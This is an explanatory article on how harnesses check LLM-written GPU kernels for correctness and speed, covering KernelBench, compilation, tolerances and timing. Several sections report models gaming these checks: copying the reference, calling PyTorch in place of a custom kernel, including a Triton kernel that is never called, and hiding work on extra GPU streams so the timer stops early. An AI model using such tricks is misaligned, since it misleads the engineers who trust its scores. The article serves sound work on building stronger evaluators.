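# How LLM-generated code is verified for correctness and speedup

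## What has to be checked before machine-written code earns a score?

Engineers use large language models (LLMs) to make existing programs faster. The engineer starts with a trusted program, the *reference*, and the model writes a replacement, the *candidate*. Separate software, the *harness*, compiles and runs the candidate, compares its output with that of the reference, and times it. If the reference takes 2 milliseconds and the candidate takes 1, the *speedup* is 2. Usually no person reads the candidate before it is scored, so the reliability of the score depends on the harness's checks.

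Researchers have studied this checking, and its failures, most closely for GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic inside neural networks.

### Kernels and the software around them

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many calculations at once. An ordinary processor (CPU) runs a few tens of threads, or sequences of operations, in parallel and runs each as fast as it can. A GPU runs each thread more slowly, but it runs thousands at once, so its total output is higher. Neural networks run well on GPUs because most of their work is arithmetic on large arrays of numbers, called tensors, and each thread can work on a different part of the result.

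A *kernel* is a function that the GPU executes many times in parallel, once per thread. The example in NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Programming Guide* adds two lists of N numbers using N threads, each of which adds one pair and stores the sum. The rest of the program runs on the CPU, which has its own memory and launches the kernels. Programmers can write kernels in C++ and a few other languages using CUDA, a platform that the chip maker NVIDIA introduced in 2006.

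Triton is a Python-based language and compiler for the same job. To multiply two matrices in CUDA, a programmer writes what one thread does to produce one entry of the result. In Triton, according to its *Introduction*, the programmer writes what happens to a whole block of entries, and the compiler spreads that work over the hardware.

Most people who build neural networks don't write their own kernels. They use PyTorch, a Python library in which `torch.matmul(A, B)` multiplies two matrices on whatever chip is present. To run that line, PyTorch calls a ready-made kernel, often from a vendor library, a collection of routines that the chip's manufacturer has written and tuned. NVIDIA's *cuBLAS* library covers linear algebra, including matrix multiplication, and its cuDNN library covers other common operations such as convolutions.

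These libraries leave out many operations. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), which describes the company's own kernel-writing system, gives examples from advertising models, such as feature hashing, sequence truncation and unusual variants of attention. No vendor library contains them, so they run on the CPU or through slow general-purpose code. Each new chip generation and model design also needs new kernels, and Meta counts thousands of combinations, more than its specialists can tune by hand. Even for a well-known operation, an efficient kernel can take years to appear. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017, and FlashAttention, the kernel that made its central operation efficient, followed five years later.

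The speedups are large enough to justify a search. Meta reports that generated kernels raised the throughput of one advertising model on NVIDIA GPUs by more than 60%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which describes an LLM system for improving algorithms, reports a 23% speedup of a single matrix-multiplication kernel. This cut the training time of Gemini, Google's main language model, by 1%.

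### One task from KernelBench

Much of the research on generated kernels uses *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a set of 250 tasks. Each task is a short PyTorch file that defines a class, `Model`, whose `forward` function performs a computation. The file also defines two other functions: `get_inputs`, which generates random input tensors of fixed sizes, and `get_init_inputs`, which supplies any values the model needs at set-up. The LLM receives the file and returns a new class, `ModelNew`, which has to produce the same output faster. The LLM chooses which operations to replace and may write its kernels in CUDA, Triton or another language.

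One of the tasks is a plain matrix multiplication with unusual proportions. Matrix A has 256 rows and 131,072 columns, matrix B has 131,072 rows and 256 columns, and the product C has 256 of each. Every entry of C is a long sum:

C[i, j] = A[i, 1]·B[1, j] + A[i, 2]·B[2, j] + … + A[i, 131072]·B[131072, j]

There are 65,536 such entries, so the task takes about 8.6 billion multiplications. The reference does it all with one call to `torch.matmul`.

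Ouyang and colleagues print a model's answer to this task. Its CUDA kernel assigns one thread to each entry of C. Each thread computes its row and column from its position in the grid, adds up the 131,072 products in a loop, and writes the total to memory. The threads are grouped into 16-by-16 blocks, and 256 blocks cover the output. The model also had to write the surrounding code, which allocates memory for C, compiles the kernel when the file loads, and launches it on each call to `ModelNew`.

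The harness then compiles the code and rejects any candidate that fails to compile. It runs `Model` and `ModelNew` on five sets of random inputs and compares the outputs. It allows a small difference, called the *tolerance*, because computers round each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Finally, it times both versions over repeated runs and divides the reference's average time by the candidate's to get the speedup. To rank language models, Ouyang and colleagues use fast_p, the share of tasks on which a model's candidate is correct and has a speedup above p.

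The printed kernel is easy to follow but probably not fast. PyTorch's version of this operation comes from a library that experts have tuned for years. When Ouyang and colleagues showed OpenAI's o1 model some examples of good kernel design, o1 began to use tiling, which means loading small blocks of the matrices into the GPU's fast memory and reusing them there. Its matrix multiplications became faster but were still slower than PyTorch's, because they did not use the GPU's special matrix units. By far the easiest way for a generated program to match PyTorch's speed on this task is to call PyTorch.

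The matrix multiplication belongs to Level 1, which has 100 tasks with a single operation each. Level 2 has 100 tasks that chain several operations, such as a convolution, the addition of a bias and an activation function. These tasks can be sped up through *fusion*, in which one kernel does all the steps while the data sits in fast memory. Separate kernels would write each intermediate result to slow memory and read it back. According to *KernelBench*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's introduction to the benchmark, a script picked the combinations at random and an LLM turned them into PyTorch code, which people then cleaned up. Level 3 has 50 tasks, each a whole network, such as the image classifier AlexNet or the small language model MiniGPT.

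In February 2025 the best models, given one attempt per task, beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks overall. In April 2026 Meta reported that KernelEvolve had produced a correct and faster kernel for all 250. The pass rate can't measure progress beyond a perfect score, so the more important question now is how reliably a pass shows that a kernel is correct and faster.

### What selection does to a weak check

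KernelEvolve needed more than one attempt per task to reach that score. It searches through hundreds of versions of a kernel and can evaluate thousands of candidates in parallel. *KernelFoundry* (2026) describes a typical evolutionary loop. The LLM writes several candidates, the harness compiles, tests and times them, and an archive stores the best performer of each type so that later prompts can build on its code. Google now sells AlphaEvolve, which works in a similar way, as a service. The customer supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is a script that compiles, tests and scores candidates. AlphaEvolve then searches for programs that maximise the score. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) report in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* that the payments company Klarna went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks.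 One engineer would need about 25 working weeks to read them all at ten minutes each.

Automatic scoring also makes repeated attempts useful, because it can find the good programs among thousands of bad ones. With one attempt at each Level 2 task, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, beat PyTorch on 4% of them. Ouyang and colleagues measured 37% when the model had 100 attempts per task and a harness picked out the winners.

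The same sorting also puts candidates that exploit errors in the harness at the top. Suppose that one candidate in a thousand exploits a timing fault and appears ten times faster than the reference, while no other candidate is more than twice as fast. Among 6,000 candidates, about six will exploit the fault, and they will outrank all the others. An engineer who read fifty candidates at random would have about a 5% chance of seeing one of them, while an engineer who read only the winner would certainly see one but would still have to recognise the fault.

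Reinforcement learning compounds the effect. The score serves as a reward, and each round of training makes the model more likely to write programs like those that scored well, so a trick that first appears by chance becomes common. The danger is greatest on tasks the model can't solve, because only a trick that passes the checks can earn a reward. DeepSeek-V3, for example, wrote no correct programs for a group of 34 convolution tasks, even with 100 attempts at each.

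Models have repeatedly found ways to earn rewards without doing the task. *Kevin* (2025), which reports on a model trained on 180 KernelBench tasks, describes candidates that copied the reference instead of implementing a kernel. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) explains that such a copy passes the correctness check and runs at about the reference's speed, so it earns any reward given for correctness alone. AutoTriton's developers had tried to block this in an earlier model by giving no reward to code without the tag that marks a Triton kernel. The model learned to include a tagged kernel but sometimes never call it, and *Dr. Kernel* still found tricks of some kind in about 10% of AutoTriton's Level 1 answers. According to *CUDA-L1* (2025), developers cannot predict such behaviour before training and discover it only once training is under way. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* adds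 that new tricks, often harder to spot, appear after each repair, and it advises people to inspect any high-scoring code themselves.

### Three obligations

A harness designer therefore needs to know what a candidate owes, apart from the tricks that have already come to light. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KernelAudit*, start from the *contract* of a task, meaning its valid inputs, its reference, the library routines that a candidate may use and the rules for timing. From the contract they derive three obligations. The output must match the reference on valid inputs (S, for semantic correctness). The candidate must do the required work itself (I, for implementation integrity). And the measured time must cover the work that produced the output (M, for measurement integrity). For a candidate k on a task t they write

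clean_t(k) ≡ S_t(k) ∧ I_t(k) ∧ M_t(k)

where ∧ means "and". A candidate can satisfy any two of these and break the remaining one, as three altered versions of the matrix multiplication show.

If the loop in the printed kernel stopped halfway, after 65,536 products, the kernel would run in roughly half the time. It would still be the model's own work, and the timing would still cover everything it does, but its output would be wrong. KernelBench draws the inputs for this task from a standard normal distribution, so a correct entry of C is typically about 362 in magnitude (the square root of 131,072), and the shortened sum is off by about 256. One comparison on random inputs is enough to catch an error that large.

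`ModelNew` could also drop its kernel and call `torch.matmul`. The output would be right, since the same library routine produces both results, and the timing would be accurate. But if the task asks for a custom kernel, the candidate has left all the work to existing code, which is known as *delegation*. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports a case from training in which the model had to write a kernel for an LSTM, an older type of network for sequences, and submitted code that called PyTorch's built-in LSTM. More test inputs or a tighter tolerance would not have caught this because, as Li and colleagues point out, comparing identical outputs cannot reveal which code did the computing.

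Whether a library call breaks this obligation depends on the task's contract. Li and colleagues compare two tasks. The first requires a custom kernel that adds two tensors, so calling the library's addition routine is delegation. The second requires a custom matrix multiplication but explicitly allows a library addition at the end, so calling the same routine is legitimate. A harness that bans the routine everywhere would fail valid candidates on the second task, while one that allows it everywhere would pass candidates that merely delegate the addition on the first. KernelBench's prompt is loose on this point because it requests custom kernels but also allows the model to leave some operations unchanged.

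A kernel can do the work itself without repeating the reference's arithmetic. One KernelBench task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off its main diagonal. The reference builds the full diagonal matrix and multiplies. Several models instead wrote a kernel that scales each row by the matching diagonal entry, and Ouyang and colleagues measured a 13x speedup for one such kernel. This is a real improvement because the kernel skips nearly all of the original multiplications and still meets all three obligations.

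The last version uses the full kernel again and changes only where it runs. A GPU takes its work from queues, called streams, and can process several at once. KernelBench's original harness placed its start and stop marks in the main stream. *CUDA-L1* describes candidates that opened additional streams and put their work there. The candidate's own kernel did the whole multiplication correctly. But the main stream was almost empty, so the GPU reached the stop mark almost immediately, and the harness recorded a very short time while the computation was still running.

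Few harnesses check for all three obligations. Li and colleagues examined six from published projects, some of which they had to rebuild from the papers, and none of the versions they tested covered all three. Three harnesses only compared outputs, two also looked for forbidden library calls, and one had guards against false timing.

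## What does successful compilation show?

Before a harness can compare outputs or measure time, it has to turn the model's answer into a program that runs. Ouyang and colleagues examined a sample of 100 generated kernels and found that 17 did not compile. Successful compilation shows only that the compiler could translate the code, not that the code does what the task asks.

### From the model's answer to a running program

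A language model's answer often includes explanations around the code. The harness extracts the code and checks that it defines the class the harness will call, which is `ModelNew` in KernelBench. An answer without usable code fails at this step, which takes almost no compute.

The next step depends on the language. CUDA candidates usually call `load_inline`, a PyTorch function that accepts source code as text. The matrix-multiplication candidate passes it the source of the kernel, the source of the C++ function that launches the kernel, and that function's one-line declaration and name. `load_inline` writes the text to files, runs the compilers, links the results into a library and loads that library into the running Python program. All this happens while Python loads the candidate's file, before the kernel receives any input.

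The compiler catches syntax errors, missing headers, undefined names and mismatched types. The linker catches functions that the code declares but never defines, or defines twice. Some of these faults can stop the build even if the kernel is correct. For one experiment in *KernelAudit*, Li and colleagues screened 1,160 candidates and flagged 191 that could fail this way because they contained their own connection between C++ and Python and also used `load_inline` to generate one.

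Python checks a Triton file's ordinary syntax when it loads the file, but the Triton compiler translates a kernel only when the program first calls it. Loading the file therefore doesn't show whether the kernel compiles, and kernels that the program never calls, including the uncalled ones in *AutoTriton* (2025), are never compiled.

The harness then runs the candidate once. This exposes faults that depend on the input and hardware, such as reading outside an array, running out of memory or never finishing. Comparing the output with the reference's also reveals whether it has the wrong shape. The CPU doesn't wait for a kernel to finish after launching it, so an error may surface only at a later, unrelated call. The harness therefore has to wait for the GPU to finish before it can tell which candidate caused the error.

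A bad memory access can also leave the whole process unusable, so that the next candidate fails even if its own code is correct. *MusaCoder* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system from the chip maker Moore Threads that guards against this. The system compiles candidates on CPUs and runs them on GPUs in isolated processes. It puts a task back in the queue if a worker process crashes, but returns the error immediately if the candidate's own code is at fault.

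In *Why untrusted kernel evaluation needs process isolation and how we built it*, the software company Union.ai reports a test of how far failure labels can be trusted. It ran 1,000 Triton kernels that a public dataset listed as failures, each in its own process. Of these, 259 compiled, passed verification and produced a running time, while 683 compiled but failed verification. Union.ai did not run the same kernels without isolation on the same machines, so differences in hardware or software may explain why some of the 259 passed.

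None of these steps would stop the three altered matrix multiplications described earlier, which all compile and run without an error.

### Turning failures into feedback

Ouyang and colleagues divide failures in generated kernels into execution failures, which include compiler errors, memory violations and crashes, and correctness failures, which are outputs with the wrong shape or values. In their 2025 tests, fewer than 55% of the kernels from reasoning models were faulty, compared with more than 70% for other models. Nearly all of that difference arose because reasoning models had fewer execution failures, while correctness failures were about equally common in both types of model.

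The categories matter because a harness can send the error back to the model and request another attempt. KernelBench returns the raw compiler and run-time messages. Cheng and colleagues write a different message for each type of failure: the location of a compiler error, the kind of crash, the largest and average numerical error, or the name of a forbidden PyTorch operation. Returning errors to the model also helps produce training data. In the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs*, a model that translates PyTorch into AMD kernels receives its previous attempt and the error when it retries.

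Ouyang and colleagues measured how much such feedback helps. They gave DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, ten turns per task and varied the information it received between turns. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten versions of the code was correct and faster than PyTorch.

| What the model saw | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only, one attempt | 12% | 36% | 2% |
| Ten turns, with its previous code | 18% | 44% | 4% |
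| The same, plus compiler and test results | 41% | 62% | 12% |
| The same, plus a profiler's timing breakdown | 43% | 72% | 18% |

The introduction to their paper says DeepSeek-R1 rose from 12%, 36% and 12% on Levels 1, 2 and 3 to 43%, 72% and 18%. The starting figure for Level 3 matches OpenAI o1's result, though, and DeepSeek-R1 started at 2%. The second row of the table separates the effect of feedback from that of extra attempts. On Level 1, ten turns without error messages added 6 percentage points, and compiler and test results added another 23. Weaker models gained less reliably. Llama 3.1 70B solved 9% of Level 1 tasks when it was given only its previous code and 5% when it was also given the results.

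Feedback worked best on execution failures. By the tenth turn, DeepSeek-R1 had produced at least one correct kernel for more than 90% of the tasks on Levels 1 and 2. Almost all the remaining kernels ran but gave wrong answers. Ouyang and colleagues suggest this is because a message about wrong values is less specific than a compiler error. On one three-dimensional convolution, the model's code compiled in all ten turns, but its output values had the same errors each time.

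Kernels that attempt more advanced optimizations also fail to compile more often. When the prompt described the hardware, DeepSeek-R1 tried to use the GPU's special matrix instructions on about half of the Level 1 matrix multiplications, and most of those attempts failed to compile. A simple loop is much more likely to compile, so rewarding a model mainly for avoiding errors would favor simple loops.

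### What a compiled program earns in training

Developers disagree about how much reward a program should earn in reinforcement learning just for compiling. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), which describes training data and methods for AMD GPUs, gives 0.4 points for compiling, 1 point for a correct output and up to 1.5 points for speed. Cheng and colleagues give no points for compiling, so a program that compiles but fails every test scores the same as one that does not compile.

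| Outcome | Cheng and colleagues | *AMDKernelVault* |
|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | −1 | 0 |
| Compiles, fails every test | −1 | 0.4 |
| Compiles, passes half the tests | −0.25 | 0.4 |
| Correct, as fast as the baseline | 1 | 1.4 |
| Correct, twice as fast | 1 plus a speed bonus | 1.775 |

Cheng and colleagues also give −1 to any candidate that uses a forbidden PyTorch operation, which they look for by scanning the code and watching it run. A third scheme, in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026), lies between the other two. The penalty is fixed for code that fails to compile, while the penalty for wrong outputs depends on the share of tests passed. Only a program that passes every test can earn a reward for speed.

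Rewarding compilation can help a model learn from tasks where every candidate program is wrong. Cheng and colleagues' method samples a group of candidates for each task and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If all of them score −1, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. With 0.4 points for compiling, wrong programs can still get different rewards, depending on whether they compile. On a task the model can't solve, however, those points reward only compilation, which favors kernels that do almost nothing because they compile most reliably.

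Cheng and colleagues have another way to get a training signal from tasks on which every candidate fails. Their system picks one failed candidate, attaches its error message and stores the pair as a new repair task. Later in training, it adds a small number of these tasks so the model practises fixing its own recent mistakes. Success on a repair task still requires a correct program.

### Code that fails to build and runs anyway

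A candidate can also hide a compilation failure if its code catches any error from building the custom kernel and calls PyTorch instead. This fallback is sensible in ordinary software, where a slow answer is better than a crash. But in a harness, the file loads, the class runs and the output is right even when the custom kernel failed to compile.

Li and colleagues tested kernels released by the CUDA-L1 project, and the custom code of 46 candidates failed to build on their machine. Of these, 17 used PyTorch to compute the core result instead, which the study's rules forbid. One of the 17, written for a Level 2 task, ran its convolution in PyTorch, and three of the study's six harnesses accepted it, including KernelBench's. The MusaCoder harness, which Li and colleagues had rebuilt from its paper, recorded the failed compilation and so rejected the candidate.

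These 17 cases show that a verdict of "correct" can describe a custom kernel on one machine and PyTorch on another. They do not show that CUDA-L1's published speedups came from PyTorch. Li and colleagues used a fixed set of software versions, and the same code may have built properly on the original machines. They also added the ban on delegation themselves, since the original prompts did not rule out library calls. A harness can avoid confusing a custom kernel with its fallback by compiling the kernel in a separate step and recording the result. Li and colleagues also never certify a candidate whose custom code failed to build, even if its fallback breaks no rule.

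### A kernel that ran on one version and crashed on the next

A kernel that compiles and launches may still be invalid. *Case Study* (2026), from Wafer, a startup whose agent writes GPU kernels, describes an invalid kernel that appeared to run 104 times faster than PyTorch. The task combined matrix multiplication, dropout (which sets random entries to zero during training) and softmax (which converts each row of numbers into positive values that sum to 1).

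The kernel kept its intermediate results in shared memory, a small, fast store that a group of threads shares. AMD's MI300X chip allows each group 65,536 bytes. The kernel declared one array of 16,384 four-byte numbers, which takes up the whole allowance, and two more arrays of 128 bytes each. The total was 65,792 bytes, 256 over the limit. A program can set the size of such an array at launch, so the total is not necessarily known at compile time.

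ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, has to enforce the memory limit when the kernel starts. Version 6.4 didn't, so the kernel read and wrote memory that did not belong to it and returned meaningless numbers after 0.020 milliseconds. The matrix multiplication alone needs about 34 billion multiplications, far more than the chip can do in that time. The output still passed the comparison with the reference, because the correct values averaged about 0.00006 and the harness allowed an error of 0.001. Wafer's engineers noticed only because the speedup looked implausible. When they tried the kernel on ROCm 7, which checks memory requests before launch, it crashed at once.

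Wafer changed its harness so that catching the next such kernel would not depend on the newer version. The harness already ran each candidate several times to compare running times, but it discarded the outputs. It now keeps them and checks that they match bit for bit when the input and random seed are the same. The faulty kernel fails this check even on ROCm 6.4, because the stray memory holds different contents from one run to the next.

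Repeated runs also catch other faults. Li and colleagues found a kernel, accepted by at least one harness, that gave the right answer on its first call but wrong answers on the second and third, with 75% of the entries outside the tolerance. Their audit compared each call with the reference. Wafer's check compares the runs only with each other, so a kernel that makes the same mistake every time will pass. The check can also reject good kernels, because when many threads add to the same total in whatever order they finish, rounding can change the last digits between runs even though every result is acceptable.

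### Repairs that give up the speed

Another weakness of feedback loops is that the easiest way to fix a complicated kernel is often to replace it with a simple one. Li, Fazzini and colleagues (2026) call this *repair by degeneration* in *CUDA Beaver*. The new program compiles and gives the right output, but it lacks the optimisation that made the original worth writing.

One benchmark contains 213 broken CUDA programs, all taken from real failures of language models. Each task includes the original prompt, the broken code, the error log and the commands for building and testing. Seven models each had up to five attempts at each repair. After every failure, the harness assigned the error to one of eight categories and returned a message for that category. A repair counted as a success if its output was correct and its speedup over the reference was at least a threshold p.

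The results depended heavily on p, the required speedup. With no speed requirement, GPT-5.4, the strongest of the seven models, repaired 55.5% of the programs. When a repair had to be 1.5 times as fast as the reference, its score fell to 15.5%. The score of MiniMax-M2.7, the weakest, fell from 13.5% to 5%.

Li, Fazzini and colleagues acknowledge that such a fall does not prove that the models simplified anything. The reference may be hard to beat, or the model's first repair may already have been slow. They therefore looked separately at repairs that succeeded only on a later attempt. About a third of these were slower than the reference, ranging from 9.1% to 56.2% across models. This is better evidence, but programs that take several attempts to repair may also be harder to make fast. A slow repair is a clear case of degeneration only if the broken version had a faster design that the model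 discarded.

In KernelBench's refinement experiment, DeepSeek-R1 produced wrong outputs for nine turns on one Level 2 task and a correct kernel on the tenth. That kernel took 3.16 milliseconds, about thirty times as long as the PyTorch version it was meant to improve on, which took 0.105 milliseconds.

A speed requirement stops a correct but slow program from counting as a success, but it does not teach the model to keep an optimisation while fixing the code. When Cheng and colleagues collect repair sequences for training, they favour those that continue past the first correct version and end with one at least 1.2 times as fast as that version. However, the first correct version may itself be a slow program that replaced the optimised one.

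## How close must the output be to the reference?

Two correct programs can round differently, so a harness must allow some difference between the candidate's output and the reference. The size of the allowed difference determines which wrong programs pass and which correct ones fail.

### Why two correct kernels disagree

Computers store each number with a limited number of digits. KernelBench's tasks use fp32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven significant digits. Neural networks also use two 16-bit formats, fp16 and bf16, which are faster and take half the memory. The fp16 format keeps about three digits, while bf16 keeps between two and three but covers a wider range of values. The 64-bit format, fp64, keeps about 16 digits, so testers often treat its results as exact.

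The computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Just above 16,777,216, fp32 can store only even numbers. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore gives 16,777,216 again, and so does adding another 1. If the program adds the two 1s together first, it gets 16,777,218.

In the KernelBench matrix multiplication, the model's kernel adds the 131,072 products for each entry one after another. Another kernel might split them among many threads and then combine the partial sums. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) treats the order of summation and the division into blocks as details that can vary between correct kernels, which rules out a bit-for-bit comparison.

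The difference between correct output and the reference varies greatly. *MKEvolve* (Yoo, Saha and colleagues, 2026) ran correct GPU operations 30 times each and compared the results with an fp32 calculation on a CPU. The table gives the largest differences it found.

| Operation | fp32 | bf16 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax over rows of 1,024 numbers | 7×10⁻⁹ | 3×10⁻⁵ |
| Layer normalization | 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 |
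| Two-dimensional convolution | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 matrix multiplication, inputs of about 0.01 | 2.6×10⁻⁸ | 6×10⁻⁵ |
| The same, inputs of about 1 | 2.7×10⁻⁴ | 0.5 |
| The same, inputs of about 10 | 0.028 | 61 |

An error of 0.001 is normal for an fp32 convolution but more than 100,000 times the normal error of an fp32 softmax. The last three rows are the same operation with only the size of the inputs changed.

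### The allclose rule

Most kernel tests, including KernelBench's, use the rule behind PyTorch's `torch.allclose` function:

|candidate − reference| ≤ atol + rtol · |reference|

Each element of the output must be within atol + rtol × |reference value| of the corresponding reference value. The relative tolerance, rtol, makes the allowed error grow with the size of the reference value. The absolute tolerance, atol, sets a minimum allowed error, since rtol alone would allow almost none when the reference value is close to zero. With both set to 0.01, the output can differ from a reference value of 362 by up to 3.63 and from a reference value of zero by up to 0.01.

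Suppose every correct output is close to 0.001, and a kernel returns zeros without doing any work. Its error is about 0.001 everywhere. With both tolerances at 0.01, the allowance is 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.01001, about ten times the error, so the kernel passes. With both at 0.0001, the allowance falls to 0.0001001 and the kernel fails. But some tasks have even smaller outputs. The correct values in Wafer's softmax task averaged 0.00006, which is less than even the stricter allowance.

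Even the looser setting is strict on KernelBench's matrix multiplication. Suppose a kernel skips only the last of the 131,072 products summed for each entry. With standard normal inputs, its entries are wrong by 0.64 on average. Most entries of the correct output are in the hundreds, positive or negative, where the rule allows an error of several units. But about 1,400 of the 65,536 entries lie between −10 and 10, where the allowance is at most 0.11. More than three quarters of these would fail, and a single failure is enough to reject the kernel.

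The stricter setting might reject a correct kernel on the same task. Yoo and colleagues found that the average fp32 error roughly doubled each time the matrices doubled in size, reaching 0.000054 for sums of 4,096 products. If that trend continues, the average error for sums of 131,072 products is about 0.002. The stricter setting would allow an error of at most 0.0011 for those 1,400 entries, so many of them would probably fail from rounding alone.

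So depending on the task, a tolerance of 0.01 can miss a kernel that does nothing or catch one that skips a single product in 131,072. No tolerance covers faults unrelated to the size of the error, such as replacing a NaN (the marker for an undefined result) with an ordinary number.

### The tolerances in use

KernelBench originally set both atol and rtol to 0.01, but a later version uses 0.0001 for fp32, according to *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026). Shah and Shrestha applied both settings to 2,638 kernels that another project's harness had already accepted. Of these, 93.7% passed under the original setting and 84.6% under the later one. KernelBench scores from the two settings are therefore not directly comparable.

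Other projects chose values in between. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a stricter version of the benchmark, uses 0.001 for fp32. PyTorch's own testing function, `assert_close`, has separate defaults that allow much less error in fp32.

| Test | Number format | atol | rtol |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, original setting | fp32 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| KernelBench, later setting | fp32 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
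| KernelBench-Verified | fp32 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| KernelBench-Verified | bf16 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| PyTorch `assert_close` default | fp32 | 0.00001 | 0.0000013 |
| PyTorch `assert_close` default | fp16 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| PyTorch `assert_close` default | bf16 | 0.00001 | 0.016 |

Published descriptions of the same benchmark can differ. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) gives KernelBench's atol as 0.00001 and its rtol as 0.01, which matches neither setting in the table.

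Tests that people write for their own kernels can be far looser. Shi found a bf16 test in Liger-Kernel, an open-source library of training kernels, with an atol of 10,000. Shi also searched the history of 11 kernel libraries for changes to test tolerances and, after checking a sample by hand, estimated that developers loosened them about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. Developers have a reason to loosen a tolerance when a correct kernel fails the test, but they get no warning when a wrong kernel passes.

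Loose tolerances can hide bugs. One kernel in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, read from the wrong memory location when a sequence with saved state started partway through a long chunk of data. For most chunk sizes, its test set both atol and rtol to 0.5 and compared only one small part of the output. When the developers fixed the bug, they also cut the tolerances to between 0.005 and 0.01.

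A strict test can reject a correct kernel if the reference is less accurate than the kernel. In one of Shi's examples, the correct value was about 0.00146491. The Liger kernel returned 0.00146484, but the test rejected it because PyTorch's bf16 reference returned 0.0018158, which is 24% too high. Across Shi's experiments, PyTorch's default tolerances rejected 24% of runs of correct Liger kernels, often for this reason. Computing the reference in a more precise format avoids the problem, but the tester still has to decide how much error to allow.

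### Calculating the allowance from the number of additions

Rounding errors have a predictable size, so a harness can calculate how much error to allow. Each fp32 rounding changes a number by at most one part in 2²⁴, or about 6×10⁻⁸ of its value. If all the roundings in a sum of N terms went in the same direction, the total error would grow in proportion to N. Usually some go up and others go down, so they partly cancel and the total grows roughly with √N, which is about 362 for 131,072 terms.

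Shah and Shrestha use this to set the tolerance for one of their checks:

atol ≈ 4 · ε · √N · scale

In fp32, ε is 2⁻²³, the gap between 1 and the next larger number the format can store. The factor of 4 is a safety margin. "Scale" stands for the size of the numbers involved, but Shah and Shrestha don't define it precisely, and the choice of definition matters a great deal. The formula gives their published threshold of 3.1×10⁻⁵ for 4,096 terms and a scale of 1.

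Yoo and colleagues' measurements make it possible to test different readings. When they multiplied matrices with 4,096 products per entry and standard normal inputs, correct results differed by up to about 0.001. The formula gives these allowances for the same case:

| What "scale" means | Scale | Allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 0.00003 |
| The typical size of an output | 64 | 0.002 |
| The sum of the sizes of all the products | 2,608 | 0.08 |

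The first reading would reject a correct kernel. The second gives a margin of about two, and the third a margin of about 80.

Shi uses the third, the sum of the sizes of the terms. This sum reflects the large numbers the program rounded, even when positive and negative products cancel and leave a small total. In 1,000,000 + 1 − 1,000,000, for example, the answer is 1, but the rounding took place at a million. With Shi's settings, which aim for at most one false alarm in a million kernel calls, the bound for the 4,096-term case is again about 0.08. That is safe against false alarms, but it can let real faults through when the inputs are as well behaved as random ones.

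Shi's tool, numoracle, applies this reasoning to whole programs. The tester writes out the reference calculation and specifies the number format at each step. The tool then tracks the possible rounding error through every operation and calculates a separate tolerance for each output element. It also checks whether correct rounding could have produced the stored number, which can expose a kernel that cuts off digits instead of rounding them.

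Shi tested the tool on 13 operations from three libraries. It raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels on each of two GPUs. The tool caught 116 of 124 faults that Shi inserted into the kernels, while four fixed tolerances each caught between 59 and 83. For a fairer comparison, Shi also tried 400 tuned tolerance settings on a smaller set of 53 faults. The tool caught 50 of these, while the best setting that rejected at most 1% of correct runs for every type of input caught 31.

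The square-root rule fails when the same rounding error repeats. Shi gives the example of multiplying 4,096 ones by a number that bf16 rounds up by 2⁻⁹, or about 0.002. Adding the results repeats that error 4,096 times, for a total error of exactly 8. A calculation that treats the errors as independent allows an error of only 1.42, so it would reject every correct kernel. Numoracle tracks shared errors and allows 17.1.

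To get this precision, someone has to describe where a correct kernel may round. That is reasonable for a library with a few dozen operations, but a language model may arrange the computation differently each time. The tester has to decide in advance, for example, whether to accept a candidate that stores its partial sums in bf16, which rounds more often than one that keeps them in fp32.

### Measuring the reference's own rounding error

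Li and colleagues measure rounding instead of modelling it. For every test input, their audit runs the reference in both fp32 and fp64. The gap between the two results estimates how sensitive this calculation is to rounding on this particular input. If r₃₂ and r₆₄ are the two results for an element, the gap is

d = |r₃₂ − r₆₄|

The audit takes the 99th percentile of d across the output, meaning the value that 99% of the elements do not exceed. It does the same for the relative gap, d divided by |r₆₄|. It then sets

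atol = max(10⁻⁸, 4 × the 99th percentile of d)

rtol = max(10⁻⁵, 4 × the 99th percentile of d / |r₆₄|)

and applies the usual allclose rule to the candidate and the fp32 reference. The two minimum values keep the test from becoming impossibly strict when the reference happens to have almost no rounding error.

The method correctly rejects the kernel that returns zeros. Suppose the correct outputs are close to 0.001 and the two runs of the reference differ by 10⁻¹⁰. Both tolerances then take their minimum values, so the allowance is 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁵ × 0.001 = 2×10⁻⁸. The kernel's error is about 0.001, which is about 50,000 times the allowance.

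If the calculated rtol, before the minimum applies, is above 0.001, the audit reports no result for correctness. Li and colleagues prefer this to using a tolerance so loose that a pass would mean little. But it may leave valid tasks without a result, especially when many outputs are close to zero, because a tiny absolute error is then large in relative terms.

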